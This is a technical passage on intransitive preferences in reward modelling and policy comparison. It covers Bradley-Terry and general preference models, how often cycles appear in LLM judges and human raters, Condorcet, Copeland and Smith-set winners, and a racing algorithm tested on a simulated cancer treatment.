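For a finite set of policies, the score u described at the start of this section exists exactly when the weak condition holds. This condition is slightly stricter than the absence of cycles because it also covers ties. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then u(A) = u(B) = u(C), so A must tie with C.

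The earlier example that no Bradley-Terry rewards could reproduce, with win probabilities of 0.6 for A against B, 0.7 for B against C and 0.65 for A against C, meets the weak condition but not the strong one, since 0.65 is less than 0.7. It takes four policies to separate the strong condition from the linear one. Suppose the win probabilities are as follows:

| | against B | against C | against D |
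|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **B** | | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **C** | | | 0.60 |

The probabilities never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom, so the strong condition holds. But A beats B more often than C beats D, so the score gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. Adding the gap between B and C to both should preserve that order, yet A beats C less often than B beats D, so no choice of u and F can produce this table.

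The Bradley-Terry dice meet the strictest condition for comparisons between outcomes but fail even the weakest for comparisons between policies. So an assumption that holds for how raters judge responses may not hold for comparisons between the policies that produce them.

The stricter conditions can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Xu and colleagues cite OPT-Maximize, an algorithm that relies on strong stochastic transitivity. It finds an option close to the best of K using a number of comparisons proportional to K, although there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

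### Scoring pairs instead of policies

A function can represent a cycle if it scores pairs. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, apply a theory of this kind that Peter Fishburn published in 1984. It starts with a number φ(x, y) for how strongly a person prefers outcome x to outcome y. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the outcomes reverses the sign, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). "Bilinear" means that the score for two random policies is the average over their outcomes:

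φ(A, B) = the sum, over all outcomes x and y, of A(x) × B(y) × φ(x, y)

Here A(x) is the probability that A produces x. The person prefers A to B if φ(A, B) is positive.

If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the sum reduces to A's expected utility minus B's, so ordinary expected utility is a special case. If φ(x, y) is the margin between two outcomes, φ(A, B) is the margin between the policies, so the win-probability relation is also a special case, whether or not it has cycles.

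| Pair score φ(x, y) | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x is higher, −1 if lower | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Bradley-Terry margin | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| x − y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cycle is strongest under the first pair score, which counts only which number is higher, and disappears under the last, which gives full weight to the size of each victory. The Bradley-Terry margin lies between them because it gives large victories more weight than narrow ones, but only up to a limit.

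Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the choice with a driver who can go faster at a greater risk of leaving the track. A designer who uses rewards must decide how many seconds an elimination is worth, and different penalties can lead to very different driving. A driver who only wants to finish ahead of a rival can instead use the first pair score, which needs no penalty. As with the gamble, though, that score is the wrong choice if leaving the track might kill the driver.

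In Fishburn's theory, a person either prefers one option in each pair or is exactly indifferent between the two. *Bilinear utility and a threshold structure for nontransitive preferences* (1990) relaxes the symmetry so that φ(A, B) and φ(B, A) can both be negative. When both are negative, the person prefers neither option because they can't distinguish the two well enough, much as Tversky's employer ignored small differences in test scores.

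Pair scores can represent any preference matrix, so they do not by themselves determine which policy is best. Choosing a policy from them requires a winner concept, whereas if each policy had its own score, one could pick the policy with the highest.

### Splitting a matrix into scores and a cycle

We can also use pair scores to split a preference matrix into a part that behaves like a ranking and a part that doesn't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on earlier work in game theory to prove, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, that this split is unique. Each policy's score s is its average margin against all the candidates, including 0 against itself. The score part of the margin between two policies is the difference between their scores, and the cyclic part is the rest.

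In the five-rater example, A's margins are 0, 0.6 and −0.2, so its score is 0.133. B's score is −0.133, and C's is 0.

| Pair | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| B over C | 0.200 | −0.133 | 0.333 |
| C over A | 0.200 | −0.133 | 0.333 |

With three policies, the cyclic part is always the same for every pair around the cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and equals the average of the three margins taken in that order. With more policies, the cyclic parts can differ between pairs, but each policy's cyclic parts still average to zero across all candidates.

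The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. Here the squared margins total 0.44, of which the cyclic part accounts for 0.33, or about three quarters. The scores alone would rank A first, C second and B last, so B would lose to C and C would lose to A. The cyclic part is large enough to reverse both of those results.

A cyclic part does not always produce a cycle. The earlier win probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 have a cyclic part of 0.1, but the scores differ too much for it to reverse any result. The split also depends on the scale. Splitting the log-odds of Bradley-Terry preferences gives no cyclic part, but splitting their margins usually gives a small one. Huang and colleagues use log-odds, on which the cyclic part of the five-rater matrix is 0.73 for each pair. A nonzero cyclic part therefore shows only that differences in score don't fully explain the preferences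 on the chosen scale, which is a weaker finding than a cycle.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to fill in a preference matrix by hand. One solution is to train a model that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one raters prefer. Such a model can represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs. Its prediction can also change with the order of the two responses.

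The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), avoids both problems. It processes each response once to produce a short list of numbers, or vector. A fixed skew-symmetric formula then scores any two vectors, and the logistic function turns that score into a probability. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a modern version of the classical bilinear theory.

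In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score of one response over another is the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability about 0.70. If instead one coordinate is the same for every response and the other is a reward, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length 2k can reproduce any skew-symmetric matrix of scores for k responses. This result is limited because the vectors must grow with the number of responses. In their experiments, the vectors are two to eight numbers long.

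To test whether the General Preference Model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four artificial sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues liken the reward models to random guessing, but a fixed ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, or 66.7%, and three of the four reward models came close to this limit. The test confirms that the new model can represent cycles that researchers built into the data, when it is tested on new pairs from the same data it trained on.

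They also tested both kinds of model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known correct choices. Accuracy rose from 74.85% to 82.29% with the small language model Gemma 2B as the base, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These are the best results from four vector lengths.

Using the models to train another language model gave mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than the reward model in all 12 comparisons. But it also produced longer responses, which such judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, it did worse than the reward model in 10 of the 12.

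Huang and colleagues point out that the circular design can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. A response on the circle beats only those in the half-circle to one side of it, and responses that form a cycle can't all fit within one half-circle. Longer vectors can represent such a response for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that vectors of any fixed length fail to do so for some cycle. A model of this kind might therefore be unable to represent an excellent answer that beats three decent answers when those three form a cycle.

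Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the circular score:

score of response 1 over response 2 = (reward 1 − reward 2) + cyclic score

Because the cyclic score is bounded, a response with a large enough reward can beat every member of a cycle. Huang and colleagues note that the hybrid is mathematically a General Preference Model with longer vectors and some of the numbers fixed. The hybrid's advantage is that it doesn't have to learn a ranking by arranging points on circles.

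They tested this on artificial data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognize the best response, which let them get three of the six pairs right while still guessing on the other three. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to recognize the best response faster than a General Preference Model with four-number vectors and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two-number vectors failed to learn the cycle.

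The gains were much smaller on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers plus a reward | 57.63 | 70.95 |
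| Hybrid, 4 numbers plus a reward | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The hybrid leads the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Leads this small are fragile. When Huang and colleagues removed one of the components meant to stabilize the larger Llama hybrid, its accuracy rose to 71.25%, higher than any result in the table. They also emphasize the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.51% with Llama and the reward model scored 73.53%. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference would be one question.

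In later training, the hybrid combined with a new training method reached a win rate of 46.8% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for a reward model and 42.1% for the General Preference Model, both used with an older method. Because both the preference model and the training method changed, not all of the gain can be attributed to the hybrid.

The trained hybrid doesn't separate rankings from cycles perfectly. The cyclic score contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51) and acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

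Better accuracy on these benchmarks is also weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, and most of RewardBench 2 marks one in each set of four. Neither answer key contains a cycle, so an ordinary reward could in principle get every such question right. The extra numbers may help the models learn for some other reason.

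## How often cycles appear in real comparisons

Better benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence of cycles. Direct evidence comes from comparing three candidates in all three pairs and checking whether the results form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that checking sets of three is enough if there are no ties. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to one of three candidates.

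### How noise imitates a cycle

Suppose three policies are equally good, so that every comparison between them is a coin flip. If each pair meets an odd number of times, one policy in each pair comes out ahead by luck. The three pairs can turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. A researcher who counts majorities will therefore find a false cycle 25% of the time. With five equally good policies, the chance of a false cycle is 88%, and with ten it is nearly 100%.

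A cycle is less likely if the same few people rank all three policies, because no single ranking can agree with every comparison in a cycle. When three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

To rule out luck, a researcher has to show that each win probability in the cycle is really above one half. With n comparisons of a pair, the standard error of the estimated win probability is about 0.5/√n. A conventional test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true win probability must be about 2.8 standard errors away. If it is 0.53, then

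0.03 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/0.03)² ≈ 2,180

The number of comparisons rises steeply as the win probability approaches one half.

| True win probability | Comparisons needed for the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 200 |
| 0.56 | 540 |
| 0.53 | 2,180 |
| 0.51 | 19,600 |

Confirming a cycle takes three such results. If each test has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 3,250 comparisons per pair, or nearly 10,000 in total, if each policy beats the next with probability 0.53. Some cycles have links so weak that they are impractical to confirm. In the Bradley-Terry version of the dice example, X beats Y with probability 0.503, and confirming that one link would take more than 200,000 comparisons.

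Searching through many policies also raises the risk of finding a cycle by chance. Twenty policies contain 1,140 sets of three, so a researcher who picks the most striking cycle needs a stricter test than one who chose the three policies in advance.

### Three responses and one model judge

Developers often ask a language model which of two responses is better, because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions. For each instruction, they took responses from three language models, had the judge compare every pair in both orders, and averaged the two results. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences were intransitive.

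| Models that wrote the responses | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each much stronger than the next | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| One strong model and two similar weaker ones | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| Two similar strong models and one weaker one | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| Three similar models | 8.45 | 20.87 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. We can therefore learn little about the responses from its cycles.

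GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and it was least consistent on the three models closest in quality. Position bias can't explain all of its cycles, because some occurred on instructions where swapping the order of the responses never changed a verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's implicit criteria produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern when responses are close in quality, as with the rater who weighs accuracy, clarity and brevity. Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced the number of non-transitive cases. Step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but increased non-transitive cases, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse.

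Both of these judges date from 2023. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three later models as judges on questions that call for a long answer and have at least three candidate answers. Each judge compared every pair of answers three times, and the majority verdict counted. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Jahan and colleagues treat a set of three as untestable if the same answer wins the first two comparisons, because no cycle is then possible. Leaving those sets out raises the cycle rate expected from coin flips from a quarter to a third, so all three judges did much better than chance. The paper does not report how many sets were tested, so the precision of the rates is hard to assess. The judges' cycle rates differed threefold, but all three agreed with human choices between 68% and 69% of the time,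 so a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to its consistency.

Researchers disagree about what to do with these cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), for example, treats them as faults in the data used to train judges and proposes a way to reduce them.

### Whole models and search rankers

A cycle on one prompt doesn't necessarily produce a cycle between policies, because a policy's win probability is an average over many prompts. If the judge's preferences form a cycle on 8% of prompts, the other 92% usually determine the result.

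Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge comparisons among 20 language models and found no cycles after averaging over all instructions. If every result had been a coin flip, about 285 of the 1,140 sets of three models would have formed cycles. A few cycles appeared when they used a single comparison per pair with the responses in random order, which adds noise.

The 20 models differed widely in ability, and a large gap between policies makes a cycle unlikely. A developer choosing between several versions of one model is comparing policies that are much closer in ability, so this experiment is weaker evidence about that case.

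The win probabilities still did not fit a single score for each model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, so a Bradley-Terry model would give them equal scores and equal chances against any third model. Yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus with probability 0.72, and GPT-4o beat it with probability 0.68.

Small departures like this can change a leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, so an unstable ranking does not prove that there is a cycle. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings.

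Cycles between policies seem to be more common in web search. Dudík and colleagues studied 136 rankers, programs that order search results, from the public MSLR dataset. They drew random subsets of the rankers and checked whether each subset contained a Condorcet winner, meaning a ranker that beats every other ranker in the subset. They compared two rankers by mixing their results into one list and crediting each click to the ranker that supplied the result. A computer model simulated the clicks of a user seeking general information on a broad topic. An earlier version of the experiment used an idealized user who examines every document.

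If a subset has no Condorcet winner and no ties, it must contain a cycle. Every ranker in it loses to some other, so we can keep moving from each ranker to one that beats it, and because the number of rankers is finite, we must eventually return to one already visited. A subset with a Condorcet winner can also contain a cycle among the rankers that the winner beats, so the share of subsets without a Condorcet winner understates how many contain cycles.

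Dudík and colleagues found that the chance that a subset has a Condorcet winner drops rapidly as the subset grows, and concluded that assuming one exists is too unreliable to be practical. The trend alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because near-ties would also produce it. If every result were a coin flip, 75% of subsets of three would have a Condorcet winner, but only 31% of subsets of five and 2% of subsets of ten. A simulation can reduce this noise by generating as many clicks as necessary, but it can't show that real users would click the same way.

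### One rater asked many times

A person or a model that answers the same question repeatedly often gives different answers, so each pair of options has a win probability even with only one rater. These probabilities can form a cycle. In the best-known example, Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles, the majority choices of six of the eight selected students formed a cycle.

In a 2011 reanalysis, Regenwetter and colleagues challenged this standard and instead tested whether the observed choice rates could come from a person whose ranking is consistent at any moment but changes over time. For three gambles A, B and C, this means checking that the rates of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to no more than 2. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many results intended to show intransitive preferences were compatible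 with transitive ones.

Tversky's experiment was too small to settle the matter. The two highest totals were 4.25, against a limit of 4 for five gambles. If those were the students' true totals, a test would need about 60 choices per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the excess, but Tversky collected 20. For the student whose rates added up to 4.10, the test would need about 450.

The dispute matters more for psychology than for the choice of policy. A designer who counts majorities gets a cycle under either explanation, and giving each option a single score can't reproduce it. But the explanation does affect the remedy. If a rater's ranking depends on the situation, a policy that can recognize the situation may satisfy the rater each time. This won't work if the rater has circular preferences within a single situation.

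A similar debate has begun over language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each question was asked in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

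Chawla and colleagues measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For items A, B and C, in order of their average win probability, they calculated how far P(A, C) fell below the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). They compared the average shortfall with the shortfall expected if each item had a single score and the same kind of random noise affected every score. The observed shortfall was too large for this explanation in nearly all combinations of model and task. Significant violations remained in every combination when they held the wording and order fixed.

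Counting violations of the strong transitivity condition does not measure how often cycles occur, because a violation need not be a cycle. If A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.65, the condition fails because 0.65 is less than 0.7, but A still beats C. Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

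Regenwetter and colleagues propose that people switch between several consistent orderings, and Chawla and colleagues propose the same for language models. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models and estimated the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight. In the runaway car task, it was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 2.57 for human answers. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did.

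But the mixture can't be the whole explanation, because in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task the estimated number of orderings was 1.00, and the earlier test had found inconsistencies there too. Noise that differs from item to item could also explain the inconsistencies. The dice policies show how this could work, since their outcomes all lie on one agreed scale but their unequal spreads produce a cycle.

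The orderings also probably don't always represent different values, as Chawla and colleagues suggest they do. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of 4.86 orderings. City populations have only one correct order, so patchy knowledge is a more likely cause.

### Many human raters

A cycle among three responses can appear in human data only if people compare all three pairs, which many large datasets don't allow. In the Chatbot Arena data, for instance, a user compares two responses in a conversation, so there is no third response to complete a cycle.

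Other datasets exclude cycles by construction. At least 95% of the 1.3 million human comparisons in Jahan and colleagues' collection come from a dataset of posts on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. That dataset counts a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Since scores are numbers, these preferences cannot form a cycle, however much the voters disagree.

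Claims about cycles in human preferences tend to rely on theory. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the pooled preferences of a varied population as often intransitive and cites work on voting in support. The Condorcet paradox shows that such cycles are possible, but how often they occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed.

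Liu and colleagues calculate the frequency under several assumptions. Three responses have six possible rankings. If every way of dividing the population among those rankings is equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. This is a useful reference point, but there is no reason to expect all divisions to be equally likely in real populations. Raters may largely agree about accuracy, for example, or judge the responses along a single line, which would rule out a cycle.

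Their main results concern large numbers of responses. They assume that each rater strictly ranks all the responses, independently of the other raters. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. With three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

With three raters, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, the 5.6% found earlier. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of those groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. A cycle somewhere among the 300 responses is therefore almost certain.

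Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on until every response is ranked. As long as the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1.

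The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for three raters and n^(−2/3) for five. For three raters, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. This conclusion doesn't require everyone to follow the model. In a panel of 101, up to 49 raters could have any rankings, provided they choose them independently of the others.

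Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. The Luce model doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Under that model, a randomly chosen rater ranks response i above response j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward. In the population as a whole, the response with the higher weight always wins the majority, and no cycle exists. The cycles come from using a small panel to represent that population.

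If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it. A panel of three raters will then favour the wrong one 26% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 0.1% of the time. Among hundreds of responses, a small panel makes enough of these errors to create cycles. The theorem keeps the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, so the errors never average out.

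Small panels are common in practice, so the result is still a useful warning about raw majority counts. It does not show that the same cycles would appear in a larger survey. Some cycles exist in large populations, and Liu and colleagues cite a real example from a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard. A designer who finds a cycle in the votes of three or five raters should collect more votes on those pairs before giving up on a single ranking.

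## Condorcet and Copeland winners: counting the opponents a policy beats

A Condorcet winner is a policy that beats every other candidate. There can be at most one, because two such policies would each have to beat the other. Liu and colleagues use this strict definition. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a weaker one, in which a weak Condorcet winner can tie with other candidates but can't lose to any of them. There can be several weak winners, and if all the candidates tie with each other, they all qualify.

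The strict definition is appealing because, if a developer deploys the Condorcet winner, nobody can point to another candidate that raters usually prefer. Finding it doesn't require rewards or a choice of opponents to average over. Removing a losing policy never changes the winner, and adding a new one matters only if the old winner fails to beat it.

### A winner above a cycle

One policy can beat all the others even when the weaker policies form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each cell shows the probability that the row response beats the column response.

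| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **Response 2** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| **Response 3** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **Response 4** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but response 4 beats all three and is the Condorcet winner.

The five-rater example has no such policy, because each candidate loses to one rival.

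### When a winner must exist

Busa-Fekete and colleagues look for conditions that guarantee a weak Condorcet winner among policies that depend on adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as how strongly a drug dose responds to tumour size. Some of their conditions are mild: the allowed parameter values must form a bounded region without holes or dents, and small changes to the parameters must have small effects.

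The demanding condition is called uniform quasiconcavity. It concerns the probability of each possible move from one state to another, and it has two parts:

- For any two settings, a setting between them must make each move at least as likely as the less favourable of the two does. The probability can rise to a peak and fall again, but it can't dip and recover.
- For any two settings, one of them must make every move at least as likely as the other does.

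This condition can hold only if every setting leads to the same states with the same probabilities, so it is stronger than Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest when they call it "quite strong". The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1, so a setting that makes one next state more likely must make another less likely. For example, if a higher dose raises the probability that a patient is better next month, it lowers the probability that the patient is not, which violates the second part of the condition. If the condition does hold and raters care only about the states, all the policies tie.

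The last step of their proof works under a more useful condition, which is that a policy's win probability against each fixed opponent changes smoothly with the parameters and never falls and then rises again. For example, suppose returns are normally distributed with equal spread, and the average return rises with the dose up to some point and then falls. The win probability against any opponent rises and falls with the average, so the dose at the peak is a Condorcet winner. The condition is still hard to check in advance for a policy with thousands of parameters.

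A weak winner exists under much milder conditions if randomized policies also count as candidates. With a fixed list of ordinary policies, a developer needs a rule for choosing when no weak winner exists.

### Copeland scores and the Smith set

The Copeland score of a policy is the number of other candidates it beats, and the Copeland winner is the policy with the highest score. A Condorcet winner among K candidates beats all the others, so it scores K − 1. Every other candidate loses to it and therefore scores less, so the Condorcet winner is also the only Copeland winner.

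Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Copeland winner always exists, but there may be several. In the five-rater example, A, B and C each beat one rival, so they tie with a score of 1. With three or four candidates and no tied pairs, a single Copeland winner exists only if there is a Condorcet winner. Four candidates form six pairs, which produce six wins. Without a Condorcet winner, nobody has three wins. If only one candidate had two, the total would be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so at least two candidates must tie for first with two wins each.

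Another way to handle cycles is to choose a set of policies instead of a single one. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set whose members each beat every policy outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that policy. In the five-rater example, it contains all three policies.

There is always exactly one Smith set. The full list of candidates meets the requirement because it leaves nobody outside to beat. If two sets met it and neither contained the other, each would have a member outside the other set, and those two members would have to beat each other, which is impossible. So for any two qualifying sets, one contains the other, and one of the qualifying sets is therefore the smallest.

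Every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than every outsider. Suppose that m of the K candidates are in the set.

1. Each member beats all K − m outsiders, so it scores at least K − m.
2. Each outsider loses to all m members, so it can beat only other outsiders.
3. There are K − m − 1 other outsiders, so an outsider scores at most K − m − 1.

A Copeland winner is therefore always in the Smith set. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this result to justify ranking policies by Copeland score.

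If no pair ties, the scores also provide a quick way to find the Smith set. When the K policies are ranked by score and the top m beat all the others, the scores of those m add up to m(K − m) wins over the others plus m(m − 1)/2 wins among themselves. The Smith set is the smallest group at the top of the ranking whose scores add up to this total. In the table above, the top score is 3, which equals the total for m = 1, so response 4 is the whole set.

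Liu and colleagues extend this idea to the full list. They prove that, without ties, any set of candidates splits in exactly one way into ordered layers, with each candidate beating everyone in the layers below. Each layer is either a single candidate or a group whose members can all be arranged in one cycle. The top layer is the Smith set, which their method finds in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of candidates.

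The Copeland score can narrow down a Smith set, though not always to one policy. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, response 1 beats only 2, response 2 beats 3 and 4, response 3 beats 1 and 4, and response 4 beats only 1. All four are in the Smith set, but responses 2 and 3 tie for the highest Copeland score because each beats two others.

If ties are allowed, a weak Condorcet winner may not be a Copeland winner. A policy that ties with all its rivals is a weak Condorcet winner, but its Copeland score is 0 because it beats none of them. If one of those rivals beats another, that rival has a higher score. Giving half a point for a tie reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

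### A race between policies

Busa-Fekete and colleagues built a learning method around the Copeland score in 2014. Its evolutionary search creates a few candidate policies in each generation, keeps the best and creates the next candidates near them. This kind of search needs only a ranking of the candidates, so comparisons can replace rewards.

Someone still has to decide how many times to run each policy before ranking it. Too few runs make the ranking unreliable, and too many make the search slow. Their solution is a racing algorithm, which stops testing a policy once its place is clear. To pick the best k of K policies, it works as follows:

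1. Run each policy that is still in an unsettled pair once more, and store the new trajectory.
2. For each unsettled pair, update the win-probability estimate described earlier, which is the share of wins when every run of one policy meets every run of the other. This share is the Mann-Whitney statistic. Two trajectories that the comparison rule can't rank count as a tie.
3. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. If the whole interval lies above one half, count a confirmed win. If it lies below, count a confirmed loss.
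4. Use the confirmed results to work out which policies are certain to finish above which others.
5. Select a policy once it is certain to finish above at least K − k others. Discard it once at least k others are certain to finish above it.
6. Stop testing a pair once its result is confirmed or both policies have been selected or discarded. End the race when no pairs are left or the runs reach a preset cap.

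To illustrate the fourth step, suppose there are ten policies. A policy with seven confirmed wins is certain to finish above a policy with three confirmed losses, because the latter can win at most six of its nine pairings. The tests for selecting and discarding appear to be swapped in the published pseudocode, since the test labelled "select" counts the policies that are certain to finish above the candidate.

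After n runs of each policy, the confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2K²N/δ) / (2n) )

where N is the cap on runs per policy and δ is the allowed chance of error for the whole race. The factor K²N is there because the race checks up to K² intervals after each of up to N runs. With ten policies, a cap of 2,000 and an allowed error of 0.05, that is 200,000 intervals, so each may be wrong with a probability of only one in four million.

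If the race finishes correctly, the chosen policies include the whole Smith set when it has k members or fewer, and all belong to the Smith set when it is larger. This guarantee covers one generation of the search. Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave open whether the search as a whole finds a good policy.

### How many runs the race takes

Let Δ be the distance from one half of a policy's closest result. Busa-Fekete and colleagues state that the race needs at most

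ln(2K²N/δ) / (4Δ²)

runs of that policy. With the same ten policies, cap and error, and with a smallest gap of 0.05, the logarithm is 15.9 and the bound is 15.9/0.01, or about 1,590 runs per policy.

The published figure of 1,590 runs is too low for the intervals the algorithm uses. Even if the estimate is exactly right at 0.55, the interval after that many runs goes from 0.479 to 0.621 and includes one half, so the race can't confirm the win. With a perfect estimate, confirming it would take about 3,180 runs. A guarantee has to allow for an estimate that is off by as much as the interval extends on one side, so that distance can be at most 0.025, half the gap between 0.55 and one half. This multiplies the published figure by eight, to about 12,700 runs. That exceeds the cap of 2,000, so the cap has to rise too. With a cap of 15,000, the requirement is about 14,300 runs.

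The correction changes only the constant, so the number of runs still grows slowly with the number of policies and quadruples when the gap halves. Even 1,590 runs per policy give about 2.5 million comparisons per pair of policies, so a program has to make them.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the race on artificial data in which the policy with the higher average return also wins more often. They repeated each test 1,000 times, with ten policies, five places and a cap of 300 runs. The race used far fewer runs than a standard race based on average returns, and in most cases it was at least as accurate. Its accuracy in these tests didn't depend on settling every pair. Even at the cap, its intervals extended about 0.15 on either side of the estimate, so it could confirm a win only if the estimate was above roughly 0.65.

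### A simulated cancer treatment

The same 2014 paper applied the method to an existing simulation of cancer treatment. A policy sets the drug dose once a month for six months, based on the patient's tumour size and the drug's toxicity. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the chance of death increases with both tumour size and toxicity.

A fixed rule compared the simulated patients. A patient who lived ranked above one who died, and two patients who died were not ranked against each other. If both lived, the first ranked above the second only if the first's worst toxicity and final tumour size were both no higher than the second's. Each generation of the search had seven candidate policies and kept three.

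Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the result with the same search using rewards, two other learning methods, several constant doses and a random dose. They trained each learning method for up to 10,000 simulated treatments, tested it on 300 simulated patients and repeated the process 100 times. No other method did better on both tumour size and toxicity. During roughly the first 4,000 training treatments, the methods that learned from comparisons also kept more patients alive than those that learned from rewards.

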